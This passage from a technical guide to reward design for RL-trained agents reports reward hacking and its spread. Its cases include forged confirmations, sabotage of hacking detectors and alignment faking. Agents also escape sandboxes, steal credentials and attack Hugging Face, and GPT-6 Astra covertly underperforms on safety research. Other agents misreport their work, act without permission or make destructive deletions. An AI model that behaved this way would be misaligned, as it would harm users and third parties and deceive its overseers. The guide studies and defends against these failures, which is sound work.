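The first half of this schedule has some direct evidence. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), by a team at Tencent, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. The reward was

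$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \mu\,R_{\text{tool-call}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

Without the tool-call term, the model soon stopped writing code because its early attempts failed on missing imports and undefined variables. With a constant $\mu$, it learned to use the interpreter but kept adding calls until it ran out of context before answering, and accuracy dropped. Shrinking $\mu$ during training avoided both problems.

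In WebShop, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent had a success rate of 77.5% with the same method, compared with 56.8% with plain GRPO. The method also stores successful rollouts and trains on them again, so the schedule may have contributed little to that gain. Wang's collapsed runs with prediction bonuses show that a gradual reduction does not always work.

The evidence for adding efficiency late is less direct. In the GDPO experiments, accuracy fell early while the models were learning to keep answers short, and it fell much less when only correct answers earned the length reward. This condition acts as an automatic schedule. When 5% of rollouts succeed, at most 5% can earn the bonus, and its influence grows with the success rate. This is simpler than choosing when in training to switch the reward on, and it adapts to each task.

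If the designer changes weights by hand, it is better to time the changes by measured rates than by step numbers. For example, the format bonus could start below the size at which guessing becomes safer than acting, and shrink once 95% of rollouts have no format errors. GRPO has to score all rollouts in a group with the same weights, or the comparison is meaningless. With PPO, the value model has to adapt after each weight change, so small changes are safer. The total reward also jumps whenever a weight changes, so it is necessary to plot each reward separately.

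Training should include the safety reward from the start. An agent trained first on success and speed may stop asking for confirmation altogether, and a safety reward added later would then have no rollouts like A to reinforce.

### Rewards in released agents

Developers of released agents combine more rewards than most experiments do, but publish less about what each reward contributes. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent from the code-editor company Cursor. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a much smaller coding agent, with 4 billion parameters. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) can act as an orchestrator, splitting a task among several copies that work in parallel, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) sets out the reward for this. Liu and colleagues list the rewards in DeepSeek-V3.2.

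| Agent | Rewards besides the task result | How they enter |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Coding style, communication, poor tool use, length | Extra rewards and penalties, with no division by the standard deviation |
| FrogNano | Length | Lowers the reward for completed successes only |
| Kimi K2.5, orchestrator | Real speed-up from parallel work, sub-agents that finish | Weighted sum whose extra weights fall to zero |
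| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Length, consistent language | GRPO with no division by the standard deviation |
| MiniMax-M2 | Process quality, speed | Weighted sum |

FrogNano's reward for a completed success depends on the number of tokens $n$ that the agent wrote and a free allowance $N$:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n \le N \\ 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N) & \text{if } n > N \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, a success at twice the allowance earns 0.86 and one at four times the allowance earns 0.72. A rollout that solves the task but hits a limit on length, turns or time earns 0.5, and a failure always earns 0. Before applying the length penalty, training discards groups in which all rollouts have the same task result. A group of four successes of different lengths therefore produces no update, so no group trains the agent on length alone. The drawback is that the penalty doesn't encourage brevity on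 tasks the agent always solves, where shortening rollouts would probably be safest.

Cursor puts most of the pressure on exactly those tasks. Its penalty is

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k\,(1-q)}$$

where $x$ is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the curvature. The penalty rises steeply at first and then flattens. With $k = 1$, $q = 0.5$ and $x$ counting only calls, the first three calls cost 2 units, while three more after the 99th cost 0.3. Cursor's reason is that users notice extra effort more on a quick request than on a task with hundreds of calls. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the model learned to make several calls in parallel. The total also includes the tokens in tool results, which the agent controls only through its choice of what to read.

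Cursor leaves out the division by the standard deviation because small differences in behaviour would otherwise dominate whenever all rollouts are equally correct. In the GDPO tool-calling experiment, however, keeping the division worked. The findings are compatible because Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, which could already call tools, whereas the small model in the GDPO experiment got the format right less than 5% of the time before training.

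The reward for Kimi K2.5's orchestrator is

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The first term scores the task result, the second rewards finishing faster than a single agent would, and the third rewards sub-agents that complete their work. The orchestrator could exploit the second term by starting many sub-agents on padded or pointless work. The third term discourages this. The weights on the second and third terms shrink to zero during training, so only the task result counts by the end. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* notes that Moonshot's public material lacks the details of data, optimiser and comparison runs needed to reproduce the method. Moonshot has since published a report on a newer model, *Kimi K3* (2026).

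Cursor similarly doesn't report the weights of its behaviour rewards or the results of training without them. It also doesn't say whether the length penalty applies to failed rollouts, where the penalty could teach the agent to give up early. Other developers can copy the structure of such a reward, but they have to find the weights themselves.

Cursor's staff watched the model during training and added rewards when it developed unwanted behaviors. At one point it began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Some penalties are specific to the product, such as one for creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. None of the rewards Cursor names resembles the shop's confirmation rule. The closest equivalent is a separate evaluation that checks whether the model edits code when the user has only asked a question.

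## Testing the reward and the trained agent before deployment

Cursor's staff added rewards when they saw unwanted behaviour during training. A designer can find many faults in a reward earlier by scoring rollouts written by hand, because a flawed reward usually gives the wrong score to some rollout that a person could write in a few minutes.

### Before training

Suppose the shop's combined reward gives 1 for a correct, confirmed exchange, −1 for any change without confirmation and 0 for everything else. It adds 0.1 for a safe success within 8 calls and another 0.1 for a rollout with no malformed calls. The designer writes seven rollouts, ranks them by the shop's preference and runs the reward code on each.

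| Shop's order | Hand-made rollout | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed exchange in 7 calls | 1.2 |
| 2 | Confirmed exchange in 12 calls (A) | 1.1 |
| 3 | Agent searches, can't find the keyboard and says so | 0.1 |
| 4 | Agent greets the customer and stops | 0.1 |
| 5 | Agent falsely says that the shop stocks no such keyboard (C) | 0.1 |
| 6 | Exchange without asking (B) | −0.9 |
| 7 | Exchange without asking, and the agent writes the customer's "yes" itself | 1.2 |

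The reward puts only 12 of the 21 pairs in the right order. The forged confirmation earns as much as the best honest rollout because the program searches for a yes anywhere in the transcript, including the agent's own messages. Checking who wrote the message fixes this. The agent that does nothing earns the format bonus because it makes no calls that could be malformed, so the bonus should require at least one valid call. The program has to compare the agent's statements with its search results to separate the honest failure from the false statement.

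The order should also hold after rewards are converted into advantages, because when every rollout in a group fails, GRPO can turn the 0.1 format bonus into a strong incentive to do nothing.

Next, the designer should run a few trivial agents on all the training tasks. One ends every conversation immediately, another refuses everything, and a third repeats the same lookup until it reaches the limit. Each should average a much lower reward than the untrained model. Suppose the untrained model completes 30% of exchanges with confirmation, makes an unconfirmed change in 40% of rollouts and fails harmlessly in the rest. Leaving out the small bonuses, it averages 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, while an agent that never acts averages 0. Training could then raise the reward fastest by teaching the agent to make no exchanges at all, so it would be sensible to warm-start the model with demonstrations of asking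 for confirmation.

The test set should also include rollouts that cheat, like the fourteen attempts that Hu and colleagues run against each verifier. A good first step is to look for leaked answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most reward hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website or in a program's version history. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, used a language model to search the logs of its own agent tests and found leaked solutions and attempts to game the grader. A designer can also ask a strong model to earn the reward without doing the task, then read what it tried.

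### During training

The total reward can hide problems, because one term can rise while another falls. The designer should plot each reward separately, along with the number of calls, the length of rollouts, the share of refusals and the share of groups with identical scores. The designer must also track at least one measure that is not part of the reward. For the shop, this could be the share of exchanges that a person or a different judge would accept on 200 fixed tasks. If that share is near 50%, two measurements must differ by about 10 percentage points for the change to be twice its standard error. Comparing results task by task can reveal smaller changes.

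| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, held-out success stays flat | The agent exploits the verifier or judge, or earns only format and progress points | The highest-scoring rollouts, and each reward's own curve |
| Success rises on training tasks only | The agent has memorised tasks or learned their quirks | New tasks with the same difficulty |
| Calls fall to zero | The efficiency penalty is too strong, or guessing is safer than acting | Success with and without calls |
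| Calls rise to the limit | The agent earns points for each lookup, or extra calls cost nothing | Progress reward per rollout |
| Refusals climb | Refusing pays better than a risky attempt, or the safety check flags harmless actions | Refusals on tasks with a known solution |
| Violations fall, and so do exchanges | The agent avoids the action instead of asking first | Confirmed exchanges as a share of all tasks |
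| Reward jumps within a few updates | The agent has found an exploit, or someone changed a tool or checker | Rollouts from just before and after the jump |
| Every curve is flat | Most groups have identical scores, or the verifier is broken | All-fail and all-succeed groups, counted separately |

These are starting points for an investigation. A fall in calls may simply mean that the agent has stopped repeating itself.

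People should read some rollouts, but they can't read enough to find rare cheating. If 5% of rollouts contain a cheat, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. If only 1% do, the chance is 39%, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 300. A language model can screen the rollouts people don't read. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detectors on programming tasks that were easy to cheat on: a language model judge, extra hidden tests and a program that detects edits to the test files. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

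Screening still misses some cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to label cheating in whole transcripts and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. The agent's written reasoning often reveals cheating, but not always. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale. This evidence may also become less reliable if models get better at altering their reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning was of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

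Screening takes a substantial but manageable amount of compute, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of the compute being monitored. OpenAI requires screening for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are supposed to pause the run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

### After training

Tests on unseen tasks should use new products, new combinations of requests and slightly different shop rules, not just new customer names, to show whether the agent learned to follow rules or only learned one procedure. The tests should also repeat each task several times. If the agent makes no unconfirmed exchanges in 300 representative runs, the true rate of such exchanges is probably below 1%, but a shop with 10,000 exchanges a month could still have up to 100 violations a month.

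Ordinary tasks rarely tempt an agent to cheat, so the designer has to build some that do. In the shop, a customer might stop answering just before the confirmation, or a note in the order record might contain a manager's password. The most revealing tasks have no legitimate solution. Anthropic added one to its pre-release tests after security incidents that its earlier audits had not predicted. It was a misconfigured hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted area. Each tempting task needs a matching version without the shortcut, so that testers can tell whether a low score on the first reflects honesty or a lack of skill.

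Finally, the agent should run on a copy of the database with the same permissions, tools and instructions it will have in use. These conditions can change the results a lot. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in one hacking evaluation. In the UK institute's simulated security work, GPT-6 Astra went beyond its assignment and completed an attack on a third party in 29.2% of runs, according to Financial Express. That share fell substantially when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope. A shop that tests with careful instructions therefore has to deploy with the same ones.

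Testing only for cheating would miss much of what users complain about. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model classified 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may not notice a cheat that looks like success, so these percentages are poor estimates of how often each behavior occurs. They are still a good reason to test whether the agent does more than the user asked.

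### What flawed rewards have taught large models

A reward exploit is a bigger problem if the agent goes on to game rewards beyond the task where it learned the exploit. Anthropic had already found that models that learn mild gaming, such as praising a bad poem, occasionally go on to alter their own reward. Its 2025 study, led by Monte MacDiarmid, used a more realistic setting. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments, deliberately choosing ones with known flaws, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

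The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it did worse on every test of misaligned behaviour, though nobody had trained it on those tests. It co-operated with malicious users, and it tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking in 12% of attempts when asked to work on it. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning showed that it was pretending to have acceptable ones. Ordinary safety training on conversations made its conversations look normal again, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

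The hints make the effect easier to study but make it harder to tell how often it would arise without them. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment outside a company's production system and, as the title suggests, found only some of the same spread of misalignment.

In a larger experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 production environments that the company knew were exploitable, to simulate a developer that had made little effort to prevent cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, gave dangerous biological advice when a grader favoured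 such advice, and tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat. Before this training, the same model never carried out an unauthorised attack in the tests.

However, the model appeared aligned when a task had no clear grader or offered no way to gain by misbehaving. Anthropic found no evidence that it sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task. The 2025 model did sabotage research, possibly because it was trained differently. The final tests therefore need to include tasks with a visible score, because normal behavioural audits barely detected the problem.

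Anthropic concludes only tentatively that cheating in training is a plausible risk factor for real security incidents. Comparing the model with an earlier version can't fully separate the effect of cheating from the effect of long training on hard tasks. A copy trained for the same length of time on repaired environments would be a better comparison.

In one such incident in July 2026, according to OpenAI, agents in an internal hacking evaluation got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, shared discoveries through an improvised message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions. An internal research model drove most of the activity, and the agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

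Training had probably contributed. When OpenAI reviewed an earlier training run for that model, it found that training had reinforced attempts to search for hidden files and probe system limits, and that these attempts had become more frequent. The tasks also mattered, since 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the required answer, because they wrongly believed the grader also checked how they had found it. An agent's beliefs about a reward can therefore lead it to do harmful work, even when that work earns nothing.

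### Quietly doing less

Counting instances of cheating does not detect an agent that merely does poor work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles on safety research without telling the user. To measure this, researchers changed only the names, comments and documentation in identical code to make the task look like either safety research or research on improving capabilities. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report by IT之家, details the results.

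| Rollouts included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points (10% against 16% of the hidden grading items) |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without reasoning that states a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without any sign of ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap. Ethical doubt clearly accompanied the poor work, though removing the rollouts that expressed doubt doesn't prove that it caused the poor work. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes researcher Neel Nanda's objection that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help.

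The gap grew from almost zero to 6 points during reinforcement learning, and the exact cause remains unknown. In some tests, one grader scored quiet withholding higher than either an open refusal or complete work, but OpenAI could not establish that this grader was the cause. It also examined a set of demonstrations that made the model more likely to invent permission limits, but that data didn't explain the behaviour on its own.

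A designer can test a grader for the same fault before training by including two rollouts in the hand-made set, one that openly declines part of a task and one that leaves out the same part without mentioning it. The grader should score the open refusal higher.

### How often released models cheat

The security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable figures in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Four of the rates in the table come from the tracker, and the others come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

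| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

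Twenty-five scenarios are enough to separate the top of the table from the bottom, but not to rank models with similar scores. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, so a single scenario could account for nearly the whole difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. The choice of scenarios alone could give Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. Repeating each variant reduces the noise within a scenario but doesn't test new kinds of temptation. Even if a model never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios, up to 11% of similar scenarios could still lead it to cheat.

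Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Gray Swan (2026) also states in its press release that it pays for its public evaluations itself, though it runs private ones for AI laboratories. A low cheating rate doesn't imply safety in other respects. iAfrica reports that two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, resisted planted instructions best.

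TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's target for the cheating rate, which is very close to 0% because agents have chances to cheat many times a day. At 0.8%, an agent with 1,000 similar chances a day would cheat about eight times. The shop can't get its own rate from the tracker, because none of the figures measures how often an agent skips a customer's confirmation.

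### Remedies

Repairing the tasks removes the reward for cheating. The 2025 Anthropic study supports this approach most directly, because preventing the model from learning to cheat also prevented the wider misbehaviour. Developers can automate part of the repair by having one agent attack a verifier while another fixes the flaws the first one finds. On KernelBench, a set of programming tasks for graphics processors, this method cut the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to 0%. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, which are more varied, it reduced a strong attacker's success rate only from 39% to 17%.

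Anthropic also suspects that one kind of biased reasoning has become rarer in its recent models because of updated training environments. But it expects cheating to become harder to prevent as models grow more capable, and a repair fixes only the exploits that someone has found.

Penalising detected cheating also discourages exploits that the designer hasn't fixed, provided the detector recognises them. As with the penalty for skipping the confirmation, the expected penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by cheating, and that gain is largest on tasks it rarely solves honestly. Cheats that the detector misses still receive full reward. If those cheats have something in common, training makes that kind of cheating more likely. In experiments on such penalties, some models learned to exploit flaws in the detector. A second detector that isn't used in the reward can reveal cheating that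 the first one misses.

The least intuitive remedy is to tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. In the 2025 study, adding a single line to this effect reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, although the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases. The likely reason is that a model that cheats against its instructions also learns to disregard instructions, while one that has permission learns only the exploit. The Decoder reports that strict warnings against cheating made sabotage and lying more likely when the model cheated anyway.

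This method, called inoculation prompting, limits the damage from undetected exploits, but it doesn't produce an agent that does the task. A shop that let its agent skip the confirmation during training couldn't be sure that the agent would ask customers to confirm after training. The finding concerns instructions given during training. Stating limits clearly when the agent is in use can still help, as it did in the tests of GPT-6 Astra.

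OpenAI is adding graders that reward an agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These address the unsolvable tasks behind much of the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI's account gives no figures for their effect. A reward for stopping can also teach an agent to give up. For most designers, repair is the best first step. They can then add a penalty with an independent detector. Changed instructions are worth testing where some exploitable tasks are bound to remain.

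### Release decisions

Several of these results have delayed or stopped a release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that entered limited internal use. Staff then saw failures that the earlier tests hadn't covered, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and restored limited access after further training and monitoring. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

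In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model finished complex tasks more often than its predecessor but was less reliable at describing what it had done. It also continued without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes this as a choice between persistence and staying within authorised limits. The shop faces a smaller version of this choice because an agent trained to complete more exchanges has an incentive to stop asking permission.

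Developers sometimes release a model with a known fault. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November even though it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to the safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes its good results on other measures harder to trust. On most alignment tests, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

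A shop should write down its limits before it sees the results, when there is less pressure to excuse a failure. It might require 300 test exchanges without an unconfirmed change. An agent with a true violation rate of 1% would pass that test only 5% of the time, but one with a rate of 0.1% would still fail it about a quarter of the time. The shop should therefore also decide in advance how many retests it will allow.
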